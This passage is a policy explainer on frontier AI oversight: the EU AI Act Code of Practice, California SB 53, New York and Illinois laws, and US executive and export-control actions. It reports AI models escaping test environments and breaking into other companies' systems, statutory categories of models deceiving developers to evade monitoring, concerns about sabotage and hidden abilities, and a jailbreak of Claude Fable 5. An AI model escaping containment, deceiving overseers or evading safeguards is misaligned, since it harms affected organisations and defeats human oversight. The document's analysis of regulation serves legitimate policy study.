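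If the risk is unacceptable, the company must add safeguards and assess the model again. The options include filtering, refusal training, monitoring and staged access, along with security measures against theft. A signatory commits to proceed with development and release only once it judges the risk acceptable, which is a stronger commitment than anything in Article 55. After release, the company may still have to restrict or withdraw the model if the risk rises.

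The company must complete the whole process before the model enters the EU market. It must repeat the process if its reasons for accepting the risk no longer hold, or if the way people use the model changes substantially. UK AISI saw a newer checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview do better within weeks, which shows why the AI Office might care about such updates.

### The Model Report

The company records its assessment in a Safety and Security Model Report for the AI Office. The report describes the model and how it behaves, the risks the company identified, the evaluations, the safeguards and any assessment by outsiders. The company must also use the report to justify its decision to release the model, by explaining why it considers the risks acceptable, how large its safety margins are, and under what conditions its reasoning would stop being valid.

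A system card, by contrast, is public, and the developer chooses its contents. OpenAI's published account of GPT-6 Astra contains many test results, but the advisory group that considered the model's safeguards worked from a confidential report. For a model released in the EU, a signatory must give the AI Office its reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable, including reasons it keeps from the public. The Code allows redactions only where national security law requires them.

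The report is due by the time of release. The Code lets a company send the full version up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith and the company promptly sends an interim report. The interim report must justify the release but need not include all the supporting evidence. The AI Office may therefore receive the detailed test results after the public has started using the model. This delay matters most for an open-weight model, which the company cannot recall once it is released.

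After release, the company keeps the report up to date and monitors how people use the model. It must also report serious incidents quickly, within two days if they affect critical infrastructure. It keeps its safety records for at least ten years, which would allow the AI Office to reconstruct a decision later.

### Models that are "similarly safe or safer"

Many new models are no more dangerous than their predecessors, and the Code requires less for these. The company first needs a reference model to compare the new one with. The reference model must either have been on the market before the Code was published or have gone through the full assessment, with a Model Report that the AI Office has received. The company must also know enough about the reference model to make a fair comparison and have no good reason to think that the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

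A new model counts as similarly safe or safer if it meets three conditions. The company must not foresee any materially different way for it to cause harm. The model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant quick benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error. And there must be no known difference in its design, abilities or safeguards that could increase the risk.

The company does not have to bring in independent evaluators before releasing such a model, give them free access to it afterwards, or publish a summary of its Model Report. This saves companies and evaluators effort, and it resembles the first stage in the Frontier Model Forum's sequence of tests. But if the company underestimated the danger of the reference model, it may carry the mistake over to the new one. A model like Astra, which clearly outperformed its predecessor at finding and exploiting software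 flaws, would not qualify by comparison with that predecessor.

### Who signed, and what other developers must show

Arab48 names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the companies on the Commission's list of signatories. In July 2025, xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta announced that it would not sign. The Commission's online answer about the 2026 changes, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, states that "most of the relevant providers" have signed.

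Developers that don't sign the Code must still meet all four duties in Article 55. They must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. The Act does not define "adequate", so they would have to explain how their own methods cover evaluation, mitigation, incident reporting and security without an agreed text to measure them against. In practice, the Code will probably be the standard of comparison anyway. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, writes that the AI Office expects developers either to have signed or to comply with the three chapters in another way. His firm represents AI companies in the EU and has dealt with the AI Office on their behalf.

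Signatories may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, a technical standard adopted at the Commission's request. A company that follows such a standard will be legally presumed to meet the duties the standard covers, whereas signing the Code creates no such presumption and does not prove that a company complies with the law.

Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 into compliance. OpenAI gets no extra time for Astra, which it released in September 2026.

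### What the Commission can do

None of these rules requires a developer to get the Commission's approval before releasing a model. The developer notifies the Commission, assesses the model, decides that the risk is acceptable and files its report. Even if the AI Office disagrees, the developer may release the model unless the Commission uses one of its powers.

The European Commission's mildest power is to request information. According to its *Article 91* page, it can demand the documents a developer must keep and anything else it needs to assess compliance. Each request must state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer first, and the scientific panel can ask the Commission to request information the panel needs for its own work.

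Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model if the answers are not enough to assess compliance, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the scientific panel. The Commission may request access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. It may also appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation. The purpose is to draw on independent expertise, according to a recital (an explanatory passage of the law) on Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* page. The Commission could therefore check a developer's claim that a model is harmless instead of relying on documents alone.

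The Commission can then request changes, which the European Commission's *Article 93* page says range from steps to comply with the Act's general documentation rules to restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model. Requests to reduce a systemic risk have a stricter condition, which is that an evaluation under Article 92 must first have raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at EU level. A worrying system card could therefore be a reason to evaluate the model, but would not by itself allow the Commission to request new safeguards. If a company offers during a structured dialogue to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that commitment binding and close the matter.

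Article 101 provides for fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. The Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, gives misleading information, refuses access for an evaluation or ignores a request for measures. A dangerous test result is not on this list, so a company that reports one honestly is less likely to be fined than one that hides it.

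### Enforcement up to December 2026

During the first year, the Commission relied on what it calls technical compliance dialogues. In April 2026, for example, it was talking with Anthropic about the company's models, including cybersecurity models not yet available in the EU. In RTÉ's *Anthropic talks to EU, including on its cyber security models, Commission says*, a Commission spokesman referred to Anthropic's commitment to the Code and the resulting duty to assess and mitigate risks. The Commission still describes these dialogues as its "first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for cases where they are not enough.

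The new powers took effect just after OpenAI reported the attack on Hugging Face and Anthropic announced that some of its models had broken into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. Reuters reported that both companies had briefed the Commission on their incidents by 31 July (Foo, 2026).

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler. (Mondaq's law-firm note *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but Euractiv had already reported them on the 26th.) Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* distinguishes two sets of requests. Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, how they act on outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they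 monitor use after release. Separately, the Commission asked more than 30 companies about copyright and training data. Later press reports often combined the two, wrongly suggesting that the Commission had questioned more than 30 companies about safety.

Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, told Euractiv that the safety requests did not go to every developer because the Commission had already been in close contact with some of them. She at first declined to name the recipients, but in October she confirmed that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies (dpa, *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic*, 2026).

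Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* describes only one formal step, a request for information, which lawyers treat as a preliminary to formal proceedings. Both that article and the summary of Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) nevertheless call this an investigation.

On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic a second set of questions, this time about the incidents themselves. It asked how many there had been, which models were involved and which had taken place in Europe. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Virkkunen announced this to journalists in Lisbon three days later. The companies had answered the August requests, and the AI Office was still analysing the replies. She added that requests for information always come first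 and that investigations were also possible, which suggests that the Commission had not yet opened one. None of these reports mentions an evaluation by the AI Office, a restriction on a model or a fine.

In Lisbon, Virkkunen also said that the AI Act requires outside experts to test very capable models. Article 55 does not mention outside experts; the explicit commitment is in the Code. If the Commission enforces this commitment against a company that hasn't signed the Code, the company could argue that it can test its models adequately by itself.

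Some legal experts argue that the Act does not cover the incidents at all, because it applies only to models on the market. They can point to the Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. Punto Informatico quotes a Commission official as replying that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that they do apply if a model escapes from the test environment and affects the EU market. Article 55 gives the Commission's position some support, because it covers risks that stem from a model's "development". But the definition depends on whether the company has released the model, and an escape is not a release in the ordinary sense. The same difficulty arises when a company uses a model internally before releasing it.

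### Objections to the Code

When Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, announced in July 2025 that the company would not sign the Code, his main objection was that it contained measures far outside the scope of the Act. He also said that it created legal uncertainty. Meta is legally free not to sign and can show compliance in its own way, but this only partly answers the objection. The Code adds detail that Article 55 lacks, and a company that rejects it has little guidance on what else the Commission would accept.

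Google signed, but warned that steps that slow approvals or expose trade secrets could hold back AI in Europe. Article 55 addresses the concern about trade secrets by requiring the authorities to keep the information they receive confidential. Developers also don't have to wait for an approval, but the assessment itself can still delay a release, particularly if the company has to find outside evaluators and give them time to work.

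Developers have since asked for a larger role in writing the rules. *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* (Borak, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind and Anthropic favour safety standards led by industry and developed alongside government oversight. The companies argue that industry practice changes quickly and that common standards could prevent a "race to the bottom". The Code already lets companies write their own risk tiers. Its critics think this gives them too much discretion, because the company that gains from a release also decides whether the risk is acceptable.

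Civil society groups have objected to what the Code leaves out. The press freedom group Reporters Without Borders withdrew from the drafting in 2025 because it saw no real protection for people's access to reliable information. The Code does require signatories to examine four specified risks in every case, including harmful manipulation, and to look for other systemic risks. But companies decide for themselves whether a danger outside the four counts as systemic. This objection matters less for misuse screening, because weapons and cyberattacks are both among the four specified risks.

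The incidents of 2026 have led to broader criticism. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) quotes Hamish Hobbs of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, who called current safeguards against AI threats "entirely inadequate". Virkkunen maintains that the EU has sufficient tools and that its rules cover a model's whole life cycle. She went further in her interview with dpa, saying that a company that considers its system very dangerous should not put it on the market. The Act contains no such rule. It allows a company to release a model with dangerous capabilities if its safeguards reduce the risk enough, and the company is the first to judge whether they do.

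Critics also doubt that the AI Office has the staff to challenge such judgements. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The Commission replies that it has set up the structures and expertise it needs. It can also call on the 60-member scientific panel and has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. But Virkkunen acknowledged in Lisbon that the Commission had no overall picture of the incidents and had learned of some from the press.

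## What do California, New York and Illinois require?

Since 1 January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and release a summary of their risk assessments with each new frontier model. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect on 1 January 2027. Like the EU, California doesn't make developers wait for the government's approval, and it sets no test that a model must pass.

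### Which developers and dangers SB 53 covers

California's law is SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Its text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total, so a developer can cross the threshold by continuing to train an existing model. Heron, the imaginary model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, would fall under the EU's rules but not California's, no matter how worrying its biology results were.

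Anyone who trains a frontier model has some basic duties under SB 53, but most of the law applies only to a "large frontier developer", a company that together with its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. California's Department of Technology must review these definitions every year, but it can only recommend that the legislature change them. Earlier drafts would have let the attorney general change them by regulation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* (2025).

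The law deals only with catastrophic risk. This means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of the following:

- giving expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
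- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

The human oversight condition may exclude much of the misuse that cyber evaluators worry about. If a gang directs a model step by step through an attack on a power company, the attack arguably doesn't meet the definition because people are supervising it. An attack that the model carries out by itself after a single instruction would meet it.

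The definition also excludes the risk from information available in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. A developer can therefore discount what a user could find in a library, but not what a user could get only from a rival's chatbot. If uplift were measured against existing AI models, each new model might seem to add little even as the total danger grew.

### What a developer has to publish

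A large developer's framework must describe how it approaches ten subjects. Several correspond to the steps of misuse screening: setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities and testing models against them, applying safeguards, reviewing the test results and safeguards before deciding whether to deploy, and using outsiders to assess risks and safeguards. Others include protecting the model's parameters from theft and managing the risks of internal use. The developer must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Nothing in the text stops a developer from weakening its framework, as long as it meets this publication requirement.

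The second document is a transparency report, due by the time a developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Every frontier developer must include basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, how far outside evaluators were involved, and what else it did to follow its framework. A system card containing this information is enough. The law doesn't require outside evaluation, so a developer whose framework doesn't promise any could report that it used none.

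These are summaries, and the developer may remove details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must explain the nature of each redaction as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. In the EU, by contrast, a company that signs the Code of Practice must send regulators its full reasoning. California's Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, receives a confidential summary, normally every three months, that covers only the risks from a company's internal use of its models.

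California's Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted in its analysis that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the disclosures. Developers have to explain whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. If Heron's developer trained a larger successor with 2 × 10^26 operations and found that it gave novices real help with a biological weapon, the developer would have to publish a summary of that result. If the developer's own framework required stronger safeguards at that level, releasing the model without them would break the law. A competitor with the same test result and a more lenient framework could release its model legally.

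### Incident reports and penalties

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

- theft of, tampering with or unauthorised access to a model's parameters that results in death or bodily injury
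- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception to get round its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour

These conditions are narrow. If thieves copied a dangerous model's parameters, the first condition would not require the developer to report the theft until someone was hurt. By then the thieves could have been running the model without safeguards for months. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, but from 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must produce an anonymised summary of them each year.

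Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which depend on the severity of the violation and can reach $1 million per violation. They apply to large developers that fail to publish a required document, fail to report an incident, make a materially false or misleading statement about their risks, or don't follow their own framework. For a company that only just qualifies as large, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue. The EU's maximum is far higher, at least 3% of revenue, although a Californian company could pay for several violations at once.

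SB 53 also protects employees who work on these risks if they tell the authorities about a violation or a serious danger. This matters because the law gives officials no power to test a model or inspect a developer's records. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the state has "no systematic way to verify compliance" and must depend on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

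### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public dispute over compliance with SB 53 began about five weeks after the law took effect. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it rated High for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without safeguards its own framework required. Nolan (2026) explains in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that these safeguards were meant to prevent the model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The complaint was therefore about loss of control more than misuse, although it depended on the model's cybersecurity rating, which is a misuse rating.

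OpenAI replied that the framework required these safeguards only for a model that combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It conceded the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the safety report published with the model. Its tests and internal experts had found no long-range autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex, but OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this ability and was relying on proxy tests.

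The Midas Project answered that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It also argued that a company should clarify its own unclear rule before releasing a model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and didn't find them ambiguous.

SB 53 exempts misleading statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, but not a company's failure to follow its own framework. OpenAI's sincere belief that it had complied would therefore not settle whether it had violated the law. A court would have to decide what OpenAI's framework required, and perhaps whether proxy tests were enough to show that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked autonomy, but not whether the model was safe to release.

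The attorney general's office told Nolan it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The complaint therefore produced no public ruling at the time on how closely a company must follow its own framework, or who bears the consequences when the wording is unclear.

### The incident that California did not have to hear about

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test and into Hugging Face's systems. According to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), the state said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Under the law's definitions, a break-in that injures nobody and causes well under $1 billion in damage can count only as deception that increases catastrophic risk, and that category covers deception of the developer, not of another company.

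In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had previously opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the company's request that developers be required to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger security throughout a model's development. These changes would extend the law to the period before release, when the Hugging Face break-in happened, but they would not limit how dangerous a released model may be.

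In November, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, reached a similar conclusion about incidents. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), Singer, Bateman and colleagues call SB 53 "a critical first step" and say that California needs to ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. They also want the state to improve its ability to evaluate AI and to prepare for AI that automates AI research. They think much still depends on how officials apply the law, including how detailed they expect frameworks to be and how they sort incident reports. Two of the report's writers have since joined organisations that the law affects, one Anthropic and the other the Office of Emergency Services.

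### What New York and Illinois add

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally more demanding. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. She objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, brought the act closer to California's SB 53.

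New York now uses the same thresholds as California, 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. Its RAISE Act covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, according to IRMI, a publisher on risk and insurance. Large developers must publish a framework that explains their approach to catastrophic risk. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendments also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

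New York's main addition is a new office in its Department of Financial Services, with power to make rules. Davis Polk's *New York Joins California* explains that the office will administer the act, enforce parts of it against large developers, and can accept federal rules as an alternative standard for incident reporting. The attorney general will enforce other parts. California's legislature kept control of the definitions in SB 53, whereas New York's office could add detail to developers' duties without a new statute. How much the act adds to SB 53 will therefore depend partly on the office's rules.

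Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in July 2026. The law differs from the other two mainly in requiring developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). This requirement applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue. The maximum penalties are the same as New York's, and only the attorney general can enforce the law, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

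Illinois's annual audits don't begin until 1 January 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the same date for the duty to have a framework, while whistleblower protections and a duty to file disclosures with the state begin a year earlier. The audits will probably show whether a developer did what it promised, but not whether its promises were strict enough. A developer may also release several models between audits, before the auditor examines how it assessed any of them.

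Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the three laws together amount to a national standard, because developers of advanced models will operate in all three states. Lawmakers estimate that these states make up about 40% of the American AI market, according to Dougherty (2026). Levi and colleagues call the laws part of a patchwork. Both descriptions are reasonable, since a developer can probably write one framework for all three states but will need an auditor for Illinois and must follow any extra rules from New York. Congress could still override all three laws, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

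### California's new rules for auditors

On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two laws about the people who check AI systems. The first, SB 813, creates a category of "independent verification organizations" (IVOs), auditors that the state recognises as having expertise in assessing AI risks. By 1 January 2028 California's Government Operations Agency must develop criteria for recognising IVOs and procedures for suspending them. The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) requires the agency to consider an applicant's technical expertise, methods and independence. A developer may pay an IVO at market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result.

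The scheme is voluntary, and the law states that no company has to hire an IVO or undergo an audit before developing or releasing a model. According to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an earlier draft would have set up a state commission to publish minimum compliance standards and more advanced safety standards for auditors to use. The enacted law keeps the recognised auditors but drops the commission, and it leaves the agency to gather and consider existing standards with help from working groups.

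A company that chooses an audit gets a limited legal benefit. If someone sues it over harm from its model, an audit's compliance with a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The company could present the audit as evidence that it took care, but the court could still find it liable. Ignoring the standards doesn't by itself make a company liable. The agency has until 2028 to identify standards, so a developer that releases a model in early 2027 may have none to use.

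The second law, AB 1405, regulates auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or carry out a "covered" AI audit in California without joining a state registry. A covered audit examines the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. An audit of whether a developer followed its SB 53 framework would seem to qualify, but a test that only measures how well a model can hack might not. The law also bars auditors from assessing their own work or negotiating for a job with a client during an audit (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). It doesn't require any developer to order an audit.

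The rules on audit reports could be useful for misuse screening. An auditor must describe what it left out and any serious gaps in the evidence or access it received. For example, if an audit covered capability testing and the developer refused to provide a version of its model without safeguards, the auditor would have to disclose that gap. However, the auditor gives this report to the developer, and AB 1405 doesn't require either of them to publish it. Certified accountants can meet the reporting and independence rules by following their own profession's standards.

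### "Trust but verify" and the criticism that developers set their own test

California's approach comes from the expert group that Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) based its recommendations on "trust but verify", and Senator Scott Wiener expanded his bill, SB 53, to reflect them. Under this approach, developers design their own safety practices because they know most about their models, and they disclose enough for others to check those practices.

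Supporters argue that this is a sensible way to regulate a fast-changing technology. Because the state risks acting either too early or too late, Singer, Bateman and colleagues would have it collect evidence first. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* also presents disclosure as a basis for future regulation. Rival developers can learn from published frameworks, and officials can compare them before choosing a common standard. SB 53 also lets the state enforce promises that companies were previously free to ignore.

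California can punish a developer for breaking its framework, but it has no standard for judging whether the framework was good enough. This gives companies a reason to promise less, because a developer that commits to a precise threshold and a particular safeguard is easier to sue than one that promises "appropriate" measures. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that the law requires little more than adopting a voluntary plan, communicating honestly about it and not violating it. Having to publish their frameworks may discourage companies from writing very weak ones, but only if customers, journalists or investors read them and object.

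Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) compared SB 53 with ten principles of AI governance and found only partial or vague alignment. That result depends on the principles chosen, but the analysis also questions whether disclosure is an adequate response to catastrophic risk. Annual audits like those in Illinois would address part of the criticism by showing whether companies keep their promises. SB 1047 had included audits, but SB 53 left them out. Wiener said in February 2026 that they might return under California's next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

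Newsom said SB 53 "does a little, not enough", according to Americans for Responsible Innovation. On 18 November 2026 he published recommendations from a new group of experts for changing the law. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the state, not the companies, would set baseline standards, and that developers would have to undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment. The state could also order a dangerous model to be shut down in an emergency. The legislature would have to enact these recommendations before developers had to meet standards they did not write themselves.

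## What does the US federal government check before a release, and can it stop one?

No federal law requires a developer to let the government test a frontier model or to get approval before releasing one. The main developers have agreed to testing voluntarily, and in June 2026 President Trump signed an order asking for early access to models with advanced hacking abilities. But the government can stop a release by other means. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two new Anthropic models, and Anthropic took both offline for everyone.

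### CAISI's agreements with developers

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests frontier models for the US government. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. According to the Congressional Research Service, NIST's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave the agency access to each company's major new models before and after release. The agreements did not provide for telling the public about the tests and did not cover other frontier developers.

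Some of those developers joined in May 2026. ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing* reports that Microsoft, Google and xAI agreed to let both CAISI and UK AISI test their models before deployment. Microsoft and CAISI plan to look for unexpected behaviour, ways to misuse a model and ways it can fail, and to develop shared datasets and procedures so that others can repeat the tests. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, argued that companies can't do this alone, because testing for national security risks takes expertise that only governments have.

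CAISI's evaluations under these agreements are unclassified and cover biosecurity, chemical weapons, cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, according to Mondaq's *How AI Governance Is Being Built In Real Time*. The agreements give CAISI access to models but no authority over their release. If CAISI found that Heron, the imaginary model from earlier sections, gave novices real help with a biological weapon, it could warn the developer, but the developer would decide what to do.

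### How Claude Mythos Preview changed federal policy

Until April 2026, the Trump administration's main aim in AI policy was to limit regulation. In March, the White House published a plan for national AI legislation that asked Congress to override state laws on how companies develop models and not to create a single rule-making body for AI (Gold, 2026, *The White House just laid out how it wants to regulate AI*, CNN).

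Anthropic then announced Claude Mythos Preview and limited access to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing. The Indian Express' *Why US has barred foreigners from accessing Anthropic's Mythos and Fable* reports the company's claim that the model had found severe flaws in "every major operating system and web browser", including one that had gone unnoticed for nearly three decades. David Sacks, an investor who co-leads Trump's council of technology advisers, later said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had come to Washington that April and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon". *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) quotes Sacks as one of several Trump allies who blamed Anthropic for the closer scrutiny that followed.

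By early May, officials were considering requiring developers to get government clearance before releasing some frontier models. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, compared the idea to the Food and Drug Administration's review of medicines. Trump called off the signing of an initial executive order because he didn't want the government to slow innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Under the order he signed on 2 June, the government asks developers for access but does not require it.

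In about two months, the administration moved from opposing most AI regulation to considering mandatory clearance, mainly because of one model that its developer had chosen to withhold. That model's hacking ability had caused the alarm, which probably explains why the order covers cybersecurity but not biological and chemical weapons.

### What Executive Order 14409 asks for

Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for benchmarking the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, helps to set the test, and its director decides which models meet the threshold after consulting other officials.

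The order bases its threshold on what a model can do, as Governor Newsom wanted when he objected to California's computation threshold. But the law firm Ropes & Gray warns that companies may not know beforehand whether their models qualify, because the benchmark is classified. The public also cannot comment on the criteria, although it usually can when a federal agency sets a standard. Heron, whose worrying results were in biology, would not be a covered frontier model unless it was also good at hacking.

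The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework that lets developers ask the government whether a model they are developing qualifies as a covered frontier model. If it does, developers can give the government access to it for up to 30 days. They can also work with the government to choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who will get the model early to strengthen their defences.

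The order counts the 30 days back from the date on which a developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", which may be earlier than the public release that press reports often describe. If a company starts with a small group of security firms, the government's review could therefore end weeks before the public gets the model. Thirty days is also a maximum, so a company that offered three days would still comply with the order. Going by the Frontier Model Forum's estimate, the full period should be long enough for a close assessment of specific dangerous skills.

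The Congressional Research Service says dangerous models could escape review if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short to reveal the risks. It also notes that the order relies on existing budgets. The order contains no passing score and doesn't set out what should happen if a review goes badly. Section 3 gives officials no power to demand safeguards or delay a release.

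Section 3(c) also states that nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The government therefore cannot use the voluntary framework as a legal basis for licensing. Developers are still subject to other laws, because the clause applies only to section 3, and section 5 preserves departments' existing legal powers, including export controls.

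### The unpublished framework

The framework was finished by the beginning of August. On 10 September CBS News reported that the White House had still not released it, so outsiders could not tell what standards the government was asking companies to meet. Neither the companies nor the administration has to publish the results of a review or even disclose that one took place. Some companies do so anyway. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had submitted GPT-6 Astra for review and called the process "productive".

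According to a Semafor commentary, the White House discussed the framework with OpenAI and Anthropic but does not plan to publish the details. The commentary also cites Politico's sources, who said the vetting would cover only the most advanced American models and exempt cheaper ones. If so, a foreign model with the same hacking ability would not be reviewed.

The commentary defends some of this secrecy. It argues that the framework's real purpose is to give the government early notice of what new models can do, information that could help it in both attack and defence and that it would want to keep private anyway. Another reason to keep the test questions secret is that developers could otherwise train their models on them, deliberately or by accident. OpenAI had this problem when it tested Astra on software flaws that were already public.

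The same commentary concedes that secrecy does not inspire confidence, and points out that governments don't use secret methods to approve medicines or test cars. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, has asked the White House to publish the framework. The group's Tim Harper told CBS News that the public has a right to know how the government interprets the law.

The arguments for secrecy apply much more strongly to the test than to the rules around it. The government could keep its hacking tasks classified and still publish which kinds of models it reviews, what access it asks for, how long reviews take and what happens afterwards. Without that information, the public learns almost nothing from hearing that the government reviewed a model, because an official might have tested it for a month or looked at it for an afternoon.

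### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, a week after Trump signed the order. Both use the same underlying model, which is in the same class as Mythos Preview. Anthropic had added safeguards that detect requests about sensitive areas of cybersecurity or biology and send them to a less capable model.

Anthropic said it had tested these safeguards for thousands of hours with the US government, UK AISI and others, and that nobody had found a way to get past them completely (Aydoğan Ağlarcı, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive*). The government did not publish its own view of the tests.

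On 12 June, the US government sent Anthropic an export-control directive. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the directive required the company to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic disabled the models for all customers. Its other models stayed available.

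The letter cited national security but did not specify the concern. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) traces the decision to an Amazon researcher who had found a jailbreak in Fable 5 that might help people carry out cyberattacks. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the information to officials, and what Reddie calls a "frenzied process" followed inside the administration.

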